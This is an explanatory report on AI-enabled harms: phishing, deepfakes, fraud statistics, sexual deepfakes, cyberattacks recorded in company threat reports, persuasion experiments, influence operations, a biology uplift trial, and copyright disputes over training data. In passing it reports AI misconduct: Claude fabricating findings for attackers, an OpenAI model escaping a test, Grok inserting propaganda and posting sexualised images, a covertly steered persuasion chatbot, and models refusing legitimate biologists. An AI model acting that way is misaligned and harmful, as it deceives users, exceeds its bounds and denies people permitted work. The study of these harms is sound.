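AI made no difference to the generic emails. It tailored emails for less than 3 cents each, which more than doubled the click rate. The person's emails worked even better but took nearly 12 hours in total to produce. At an assumed wage of $30 an hour, they cost $3.50 each, or more than $14 per click, compared with about 30 cents per click for the automated emails. This is consistent with Heiding and colleagues' estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

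Targets with the longest profiles clicked significantly less often than those with short or medium ones. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and strayed off topic, but kept to the facts they were given when there were only a few.

The 10 per cent figure could be too high for a real attack, because the university let the emails through its spam filter, and a click is still several steps short of a loss. It could also be too low, because the staff had just received a warning and training materials. The team also deliberately used modest models, much weaker than those criminals can now download, and did not try to perfect the attack.

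Familiarity with phishing may not help people much. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing (2026)*, people with moderate knowledge of phishing rated either AI-written emails based on social media posts or real phishing emails from an industry archive. The AI-written emails scored higher on average for realism (4.17 against 3.77) and aroused less suspicion. Readers were less suspicious of AI-written emails that seemed more personal.

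### Telling a fake voice or face from a real one

People do little better with voices and faces. In 2022 Sophie Nightingale and Hany Farid asked 315 people to sort photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones, and they were right 48 per cent of the time, about the same as chance. When Kimberly Mai and colleagues played real and synthetic speech to 529 people in 2023, the listeners identified 73 per cent of the fakes. But in 2025 Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid reported that people recognised an AI voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time. When people heard a clone alongside the real speaker, they thought the two were the same person in about 80 per cent of cases.

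The broadest summary is a 2024 review in which Alexander Diel and colleagues pooled 56 studies, with 86,155 participants, of how well people detect deepfakes. Average accuracy across pictures, sound, video and text was 55.5 per cent, with a margin of error that included chance. Many of the fakes came from tools that are now obsolete. The participants also knew that they were looking for fakes, unlike a grandparent who answers a call from what sounds like a relative crying.

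### How much fraud involves AI

In 2025 the FBI counted internet crime complaints involving AI separately for the first time. Of 1,008,597 complaints, 22,364 (2.2 per cent) mentioned AI. These accounted for $893 million (4.3 per cent) of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, and people aged 60 and over reported $352 million.

The bureau labels any complaint that mentions artificial intelligence "AI Related". This leaves out victims who never realised that AI was involved, and could include victims of a fake fund that merely advertised an AI trading robot. The FBI thinks many victims do not notice AI, and cites the gap between the $632 million and the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams of all kinds. That is plausible, but the gap does not prove it, since some of those scams may not have involved AI.

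Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) gives a higher share. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026, and 472 said a scam had cost them or someone in their household money in 2025. Among them, 12 per cent said the costliest scam involved AI or a deepfake. With only 472 cases, the margin of error is about 5 points, so the share could be anywhere from 7 to 17 per cent.

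Gallup also estimates that 15.1 million adults lost money to scams in 2025. If 12 per cent of them encountered AI, that would be about 1.8 million people, some 80 times the number of complaints to the FBI. Part of the gap arises because Gallup asked every victim directly about AI, while the FBI's label depends on whether the person thought to mention it. More of the gap comes from people who never complain. Only 13 per cent of the scams in Gallup's survey were reported to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer fraud, or to federal law enforcement. The rate was 3 per cent for losses under $125 and 20 per cent for losses of $2,000 or more, so official figures over-represent larger losses. Many victims who told nobody thought a report would not get their money back, or did not know where to send one.

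Estimates of total losses vary just as widely. Consumers reported $15.9 billion in fraud losses to the FTC in 2025, including $3.5 billion to scammers who impersonated a business, an official or somebody else the victim would trust. Gallup estimates the true total for all scams at $68 billion, with a range of $33 billion to $114 billion. The range is wide because a few people lose very large sums. The typical loss was $500, but the average was in the thousands, and a few more large losses in the sample would have raised it substantially. The FTC's estimate for 2024, which accounts for unreported fraud, goes as high as $195.9 billion, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*.

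The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, has tried to correct the FBI's figure for AI-enabled fraud too. Its *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates the true cost at $6.3 billion, about seven times the FBI's figure. The group's estimate for online crime as a whole is also about seven times the FBI's, so it seems to have assumed that victims of AI fraud report it as often as other victims do and always recognise the AI.

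Victims have little chance of recognising AI in a scam. A victim of romance-baiting who receives an affectionate message cannot know whether the scammer typed it or pasted it from a chatbot. A phone call with a cloned voice usually leaves no recording to examine. Some victims probably make the opposite mistake and blame a deepfake when the caller was a skilled human impostor. Gallup's 12 per cent is best read as the share of scams in which somebody noticed or suspected AI. The share that used it may be much larger.

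### Sexual images made without consent

In 2019 the Dutch company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent of them as non-consensual pornography. Everyone depicted on the pornographic sites it studied was a woman. Most were actresses or musicians, because the software then needed a lot of footage of each person. "Nudify" apps, which are harmful by design, now need only one ordinary photograph, so people can use them against classmates, colleagues and former partners.

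Surveys suggest that a small but not negligible share of adults have been victims of sexual deepfakes. Rebecca Umbach and colleagues questioned more than 16,000 people in ten countries for a study published in 2024, and 2.2 per cent said they had been victims.

The figures for young people are higher. In a survey of 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, published in 2025 by Thorn, an American child-protection charity, about one in eight knew somebody who had been targeted with deepfake nudes, and one in 17 said they had been targeted themselves. In February 2026 the United Nations children's agency, Unicef, published estimates from surveys in 11 countries. At least 1.2 million children there said that somebody had turned pictures of them into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, one child in 25 said so. These numbers depend on what children were willing to tell an interviewer,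 and they leave out any child who does not know that such a picture exists.

Sexual deepfakes also make blackmail easier. In sextortion, a criminal threatens to publish intimate pictures unless the victim pays or sends more. The criminal once had to trick the victim into sending the first picture, but can now make one from a school photograph. The FBI received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025 and referred more than 5,700 involving minors to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Only 1,764 extortion complaints of any kind mentioned AI, though here too the victim may not know how the criminal got the picture.

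In 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it taken down, found 20,254 AI-generated images posted in one month to a single forum on the dark web, where users' identities are hidden. Its analysts examined the 11,108 images most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Most of those were realistic enough for the law to treat them like photographs. The IWF also found 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025, and placed about two thirds of the 2025 videos in the most severe legal category.

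The rise from 13 to 3,440 in one year partly reflects where the analysts looked, and nobody knows how much material they missed. But a change that large is hard to explain without a real increase, and video generators improved greatly over the same period. Offenders often start from pictures of real children, including children whose abuse is already on record, so this material can harm real children, although some people call it victimless because no camera was present. Police can also lose time trying to identify and rescue a child who does not exist.

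### The Grok images of early 2026

Until the end of 2025, making such pictures usually meant finding a specialised app or a model that allowed it. Then it briefly became possible on X, one of the world's largest social networks. X was owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users could prompt xAI's chatbot, Grok, by replying to a post. In late December they began replying to women's photographs with instructions to put the woman in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly underneath the original. Some of the pictures showed children.

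The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok posted over 11 days. From this sample, it estimated that Grok had posted about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. The figure for children is therefore based on only about 100 images in the sample. *The New York Times* made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days.

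Both estimates count sexualised images rather than victims. The Center included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones. It did not look at the users' instructions, so its total mixes altered photographs of real women with images of people Grok invented. Nobody has published a reliable count of the women affected.

On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images with Grok in replies, a change the British government called insulting to victims. About five days later, the company announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs on X to show real people in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. Reporters who tested the separate Grok app shortly afterwards could still make such pictures. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and California's attorney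 general had opened investigations. The European Commission opened its own on 26 January.

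## Cyberattacks, political influence and weapons

Hackers, propagandists and weapons makers were at work long before chatbots existed, so assessing the risk from AI requires knowing how much more harm they can do with it, not just that some of them use it.

### Uplift

Uplift is the chance that somebody succeeds at a harmful task with AI, minus their chance of succeeding with other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary software. If 5 per cent of attempts at some crime succeed without AI and 8 per cent succeed with it, the uplift is three percentage points, or 30 more successes in every 1,000 attempts. The same change can also be reported as a 60 per cent increase in the chance of success, which makes it sound much worse.

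This definition leaves out the number of attempts. If AI makes the crime so cheap that people try it 3,000 times instead of 1,000, they succeed 150 times instead of 50, even though each attempt still has a 5 per cent chance of success. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, uses the word "uplift" more broadly. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, judged by the speed, scale and depth of what they do.

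A transcript of a chatbot giving someone dangerous information does not by itself show uplift. The same information may be on the first page of search results, or it may be wrong in ways a beginner could not detect. Even correct information may be useless to someone who lacks the equipment, money or manual skill for the next step. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare how many people succeed in two similar groups, one with AI and one without. They can do this for persuasion and, at some expense, for laboratory work. They cannot do it with working criminals, so the evidence on cyberattacks is of a different kind.

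### Attacks on computer systems

Most of the public evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe people they have caught misusing their models. In each case below, a person chose to attack, unlike the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's model got out of a test.

In August 2025, Anthropic disclosed an early case, a data-extortion campaign summarised in Particle.news' *Anthropic Reports Real-World Criminal Use of Claude, Tightens Safeguards*. The campaign hit 17 organisations in one month, including health care providers, government bodies and religious institutions, and some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Claude helped decide how to get in and which data to steal, and it drafted the demands.

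The case that drew the most attention came three months later. Anthropic said in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 targets around the world. It estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the spies had to check its results.

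Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they are not typical of misuse.

| Attackers | Targets and losses | What AI did, and what people did |
|---|---|---|
| Spies whom Anthropic links to the Russian state | More than 20 organisations, chiefly Ukrainian and European governments, armed forces and drone makers | AI worked at every stage; people chose each target |
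| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a data-theft collective | An airline, an energy company and a technology provider that lost over a terabyte of data, among others | In one theft affecting more than 40 companies, agents did nearly all the work |
| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations; the group took students' and citizens' personal data | Agents looked for software flaws while their owners were away; people stepped in during intrusions |
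| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including European political parties and media; the activist got into at least 14 | One person directed teams of agents |
| Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies in four days | Agents repeated one attack on every company; all attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model failed |

Anthropic finds that none of these operations depended on a method entirely new to defenders. AI supplied the labour that used to set a state agency apart from a lone hacker. People still picked the targets, reviewed the results and worked out how to make money from them. The degree of automation was a poor guide to severity, since a person directed every step in several of the worst break-ins.

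Google has found at least one case in which AI did more than save attackers labour. In May 2026, it reported the first attacker it had seen with a tool, probably developed with AI, for exploiting a flaw that the software's maker did not know about. The attacker planned to use the tool on a large scale, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by finding the flaw first. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in September the company described both criminals and states using AI to automate their attacks. Google's November announcement has a stronger title, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), and also advertises a Google security product that runs on its Gemini model. Google's findings are still worth taking seriously, but its commercial interest makes independent evidence desirable.

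### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's espionage report of November 2025 met with considerable doubt. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see the logs, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Experts quoted in TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* thought the company had played down the human role. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* criticises Anthropic for publishing no technical traces of the campaign, such as the addresses of the computers involved. Governments usually publish these when they expose a hacking campaign, so that other organisations can look for them on their own networks. Anthropic also told CyberScoop that it could not share all the evidence that had led it to blame China.

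The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. A program can send thousands of routine commands while a person makes five decisions, and the decisions may be the difficult part. The figure also does not measure how much AI added to what the group could do, because the group might have carried out the same campaign with more staff.

The 2026 report answers some of these objections. Anthropic published technical traces for several cases, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods two months earlier. Outsiders can confirm that some of the attacks happened, but they still cannot tell how much of the work Claude did, because only Anthropic has the conversations.

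Each company also sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes criminals and propagandists who fitted AI into their existing routines and appeared to use several companies' models. No company sees what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year, and 67.3 per cent had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The figure indicates what the banned users wanted, but not how many of the tools worked or whether the users could have found similar ones online.

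The best evidence in these reports that AI makes attackers more capable is the case of a French-speaking activist. Working alone, the activist broke into at least 14 organisations, took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions, and built a search engine for finding members of a political movement by name. Lone hackers did serious damage before AI, but doing all of this within a few months would have been a remarkable amount of work for one of them. Nobody can measure how much AI helped, because there is no comparable case without AI.

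### Persuasion in experiments

Research on political persuasion has control groups, which the work on cyberattacks lacks. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

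The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and AI moved it 4.6 points more. Professional canvassers did slightly worse than the debaters. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

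Much of AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half to write, while the AI replied almost instantly with 294 words. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were making things up.

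The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about giving to charity.

These participants had signed up for a paid study and then sat through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built one with the usual features and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's opinion of a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everyone) whenever the subject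 came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot throughout, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.49. The team estimates that in a ballot on the question, these changes would have shifted the vote by 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain, with a range from about −2 to +4.

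The hidden persuasion was weak mainly because the chatbot had so few chances to attempt it. After five weeks, it had mentioned a basic income to only a third of the users it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered the subject. Even if the entire effect came from the other 60 per cent, the effect on them was still small.

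A shift of 1 point would decide a close election if a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users produced it. But Velez and colleagues chose basic income as their topic because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily in talk about jobs and money. Views on a presidential candidate are probably harder to change. The people best placed to try would be those who run the chatbot, and if a developer secretly steered its own users, that would be harm by design, not misuse. Such steering need not be subtle. In May 2025, people noticed that Grok had begun inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball.

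### The reach of covert campaigns

The people behind the covert influence campaigns that AI companies expose mostly use AI to write posts and articles, and rarely to hold long conversations. Usually, almost nobody reads what they publish.

Anthropic rates influence campaigns on the Breakout Scale, a six-category measure of how far their content spreads. Category One content stays within a single community on a single platform. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 fake news sites, which published at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages but reached only Category Two. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics also reached only Category Two, despite having about a thousand fake accounts on X. Its dashboards showed millions of views, but the operators could set how many artificial views each target received. A man in rural Bangladesh, who wrote that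 "no one knows the news is fake", produced at least 300 invented news stories and reached Category Three.

In the Category Four campaign, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare pro-Russian material for a local radio station, which broadcast it daily. Among Anthropic's nine cases, the largest real audiences came through state media of this sort, which already had listeners before it used AI.

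OpenAI found something similar in October 2026. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names. OpenAI rated the Russian campaign Category Five, the highest rating it had given to any operation it had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) explains that much of the material they published was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians. The campaign with the greatest reach therefore owed little of that reach to AI-written propaganda. Some of the successes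 are also the operators' own claims, which they had reason to exaggerate to their superiors.

These failures are only partly reassuring. AI companies often catch a campaign while its operators are still preparing it, so some fail only because somebody intervened. A campaign can also do harm without a large audience. In one of Anthropic's cases, the operators cloned a real activist's account and held live conversations with his contacts inside Iran, where a single indiscreet reply could put somebody in prison.

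The companies also have an interest in some of these stories. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* described accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming AI data centres, which OpenAI needs, for higher electricity prices. The campaign may well have been inauthentic, but many real Americans make the same complaint.

### Military software

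Anthropic's September report also covers people who used Claude to develop conventional weapons. A small freelance team with ties to a Russian university worked on software that would let drones choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team tested parts of it on real hardware and trained it on combat footage from Ukraine. In another case, a Chinese defence researcher built a program that ranked the order in which to suppress an enemy's radars and missile sites. Partway through the work, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.

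Both are clearly misuse, since Anthropic forbids such work, but it is less clear how much AI helped. Russia and China employ many engineers who can write military software, so AI may have saved these developers months of work without giving either country a weapon it could not have built otherwise. The same help could matter more to a small armed group with no engineers.

### The biology trial

AI developers worry more about biological weapons than about most other misuse, because one successful attack could kill a very large number of people. The best public measurement of how much AI helps people with the relevant laboratory work is a trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory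 to attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to a group that could use the internet without AI, and 77 to a group that could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters switched off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

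The main test was whether a participant completed all three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did slightly worse, but a difference of one person means very little.

The planners had expected far more people to succeed. They designed the trial to detect a rise from about 19 to 40 per cent, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed predicted a rise from 12 to 27 per cent. The result rules out anything like those success rates for beginners using mid-2025 models in these conditions. It does not rule out a substantial relative increase from a low base, because the data are compatible with anything from a three-quarters cut in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the trial would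 probably have missed a smaller rise, such as one from 5 to 8 per cent.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69 per cent succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the AI group's success rate was typically an estimated 1.4 times that of the others, though the range again included no benefit. Participants with AI found it less useful by the end than in the second week, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

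Participants in the trial did not have to find a laboratory or buy materials without attracting attention, as a terrorist would, but they had to work alone and could not ask anyone for help. The results are also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions. The models used in the trial are now more than a year old.

### Why developers act before there is proof

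Several AI companies have set risk thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stricter safeguards. In May 2025, a month before the trial began, Anthropic applied such safeguards to Claude Opus 4, one of the models the participants would use. The company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people with basic scientific training make known weapons, though it had not established this. OpenAI took a similar precaution with an agent in July 2025.

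The companies have gone further with newer models. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document published with the model in September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as reaching the threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that in November the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. In its September threat report, Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly unable to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that for current models, which can assist with complex research, "the evidence is no longer certain".

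This is compatible with the trial. Hong and colleagues found no proof that older models help beginners much, but the developers cannot rule out that newer models help experts. A trial of this kind also takes months to run and publish, and by then the companies have released better models. It makes sense to act on weaker evidence when the possible harm is greater. Thirty more successes in 1,000 attempts at petty fraud would be a nuisance, but one more success in making a pandemic virus could be a disaster. The drawback is that models sometimes refuse requests from legitimate biologists.

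Anthropic offers five cases as evidence that the concern is practical. In one, its filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The request came through a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. The proposed research, at a military institute, aimed to increase the transmissibility of the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, and its ability to evade immunity. Such research can also help develop vaccines, and Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. The cases show that people doing sensitive work want these models badly enough to evade restrictions, but not that the models made a weapon more likely.

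### Comparing the three fields

Of the three, AI-assisted cyberattacks have the best-documented harm. Organisations have lost data, and some have received ransom demands. AI plausibly makes attackers more capable, but this uplift has not been measured. For political influence, the evidence of uplift is stronger than the evidence of harm. Careful experiments show that AI can persuade, but most of the exposed campaigns reached few people or relied on older media. For biological weapons, both the harm and the uplift are uncertain. The known cases stopped well short of an attack, and the main trial was too small to establish whether there was uplift even from the now outdated models it tested.

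A hospital can justify spending on defenses against cyberattacks by pointing to past ones. The case for guarding against an AI-assisted biological attack rests on how much could be lost, and would be just as strong if nobody ever attempted one. This difference is another reason for caution about the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, which combined AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks in a single estimate.

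## Data taken to train models, and what the models retain

The harm described so far came from people using AI systems. People also complain about how developers get the data to build these systems, and often call it data theft. The term covers data that someone takes or exposes without permission, whether to build AI, from an AI system or by using one. For training data, it groups together four complaints: that developers copied works without a licence, that they got the works from pirate sources, that they collected personal data without consent, and that they broke the terms of the websites they copied. A developer who takes an illegally uploaded portrait of a stranger from a site that forbids automatic copying could face all four, but each complaint has a different victim and raises different legal questions.

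### Copying works without a licence

The case for calling this theft is that developers took work that its owners sell. Publishers charge to license their archives, and a developer who copies an archive without paying avoids the fee. The resulting product may then compete with the people whose work went into it. News publishers make this argument in their lawsuits against OpenAI, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026).

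The case against calling this theft is that a thief deprives the owner of the stolen thing, whereas a novelist whose book is used to train a model still has the book and can keep selling it. Copyright protects an author's wording but not facts, ideas or style, which human readers learn from books without paying extra. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey argued in 2021 that the law should hold people and machines to the same standard. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) summarises their view as being that training is probably lawful if the finished model does not directly generate competing content. In 1985 the US Supreme Court declined to treat bootleg Elvis Presley records as stolen goods, reasoning that infringing a copyright is not the same as taking property.

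This is a good argument against the word "theft", but a weaker defence of the practice. Copying a film doesn't take it from the studio either, but copyright exists because copying can ruin the owner's sales. It is harder to tell whether models damage the market for the works they were trained on.

American courts deal with that question through fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Judges consider the purpose of the use (particularly whether it is "transformative", meaning it does something new with the work), the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025, two judges in California ruled for AI developers on training within two days of each other, but disagreed about the effect on the market.

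In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup found that training Claude on books was highly transformative. He compared the authors' fear of competition to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write will lead to more books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison because no schoolchild can produce competing works in the quantities that a model can. He thought that flooding the market in this way, or "market dilution", would often make unlicensed training unlawful. Meta still won because the 13 authors who sued had not produced evidence of this. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that both judges also noted the lack of compelling evidence that the models could output the plaintiffs' books.

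The first American appeal ruling on AI training and fair use went against the developer. In September 2026, the Third Circuit court of appeals upheld Thomson Reuters' victory over Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used material derived from Thomson Reuters' summaries of legal points to build a rival search tool. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, considers the decision a warning to the makers of chatbots in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026). But the judges stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Ross also competed directly with the source of its data, which would count against it even on Lemley and Casey's view.

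The largest case is still undecided. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and its suit is now before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, along with about a dozen similar ones. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, puts the number of works at issue at 10.8 million. In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to settle the fair use question without a trial. He accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November but had not ruled by mid-month. The US government supports the fair use defence. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, supports neither side. It told the court that training is probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers, as ChatGPT does, probably is not.

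OpenAI told the court in October that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200. The count of 24 comes from one side in the case, and it indicates how often ordinary users receive copied text, not how much text the model has retained.

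### Pirated copies

"Theft" fits better when a developer downloads a pirated book that it could have bought. Anthropic collected more than seven million pirated copies and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup considered this library separately from the training and found that fair use did not excuse it. Facing a trial over damages, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. A new judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections (Pawlak, *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, 2026). Several appeals followed (Writer Beware, *Anthropic Settlement Update*, 2026). The settlement compensates authors for the pirated copies, but it does not change Alsup's ruling on training or set a precedent for other developers.

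A defender of the developers can reply that the author still has the book, and that if training on it is lawful, the source of the file should not matter. Judge Chhabria came close to this view in *Kadrey*, treating Meta's downloads from pirate libraries as a step towards a lawful use, though a separate claim that Meta had distributed pirated files remained open. The reply would be stronger if developers had no alternative to pirated files, but Anthropic later bought and scanned millions of printed books.

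### Faces and other personal data

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied photographs of people from social networks, news sites and other web pages. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person give similar lists. A police officer can upload a picture of a stranger and get back the closest matches, with links to the pages they came from. The company claimed to have about 3 billion images when *The New York Times* exposed its work in January 2020, and more than 30 billion by 2023.

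Clearview did not ask the people in the pictures for permission. Somebody who posts a wedding photograph has not agreed to let the police search it indefinitely for a matching face, and people cannot change their faces as they would a stolen password. Clearview replied that the pictures were already public and that the American right to free speech protected its collecting and analysing them. "Theft" is an odd word for this, since nobody owns a face as property and the copyright in a photograph usually belongs to the photographer. The harm is a serious loss of privacy, because people can no longer walk past a camera without a stranger being able to learn their name.

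In a 2022 settlement under an Illinois law that requires consent for collecting face data, Clearview agreed to stop selling access to its database to most private businesses in the United States. The Dutch data protection authority fined the company €30.5 million in 2024 for collecting face data illegally. Clearview, which has no office in the European Union, called the decision unenforceable.

### Breaking a site's terms

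Many websites have terms of use that forbid scraping, the automatic copying of their pages. Some also publish a file called robots.txt, which lists pages that automatic programs should not visit but does not block them. Site owners can argue that they pay to attract, host and moderate the material, and that scrapers who ignore their rules benefit from that spending. But terms of use are at most a contract. A visitor who never opened an account may not have agreed to them, and the site often does not own what its users wrote.

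American courts have mostly treated scraping as a question of contract. In 2022, an appeals court found that hiQ, a data company, had probably not broken federal anti-hacking law by scraping public LinkedIn profiles. A trial judge later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2024, another judge ruled that Meta's terms did not stop the company Bright Data from collecting public pages while logged out. OpenAI says in the *New York Times* case that it took articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that follows its own robots.txt policy, and that it did not bypass paywalls. If so, OpenAI may not have directly broken any site's terms, though the publishers' complaint about copying would stand.

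### Whether a model contains copies

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from". If a model does contain copies, a copyright owner may be able to object to the finished model as well as to the training. In November 2025, two European courts reached different conclusions, within a week of each other, on whether a model contains copies.

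The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, in London. Getty dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge held that the model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow point about its trade marks, which had appeared in some generated pictures. It later got permission to appeal the ruling that the model was not an infringing copy.

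In Munich, the German music rights society GEMA showed that simple requests led ChatGPT to reproduce the lyrics of well-known German songs. The court held that both the lyrics in the answers and the lyrics memorised in the model were infringing copies. OpenAI appealed. The two courts applied different laws and heard different evidence, and their disagreement means that a good deal depends on how much of its training data a given model has retained.

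### Why models memorise, and how to measure it

Memorisation occurs when a model retains passages of its training data closely enough to reproduce them. Each time a passage appears in training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make each word of the passage slightly more likely to follow the words before it. If the passage appears once, adjustments for billions of other sentences largely outweigh the effect. If it appears thousands of times, the adjustments accumulate until the model gives each correct next word a very high probability.

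Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model whose training did not include whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could reproduce only a few famous quotations that appear all over the web, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Repetition only partly explains memorisation, and researchers do not fully understand why models memorise some passages and not others.

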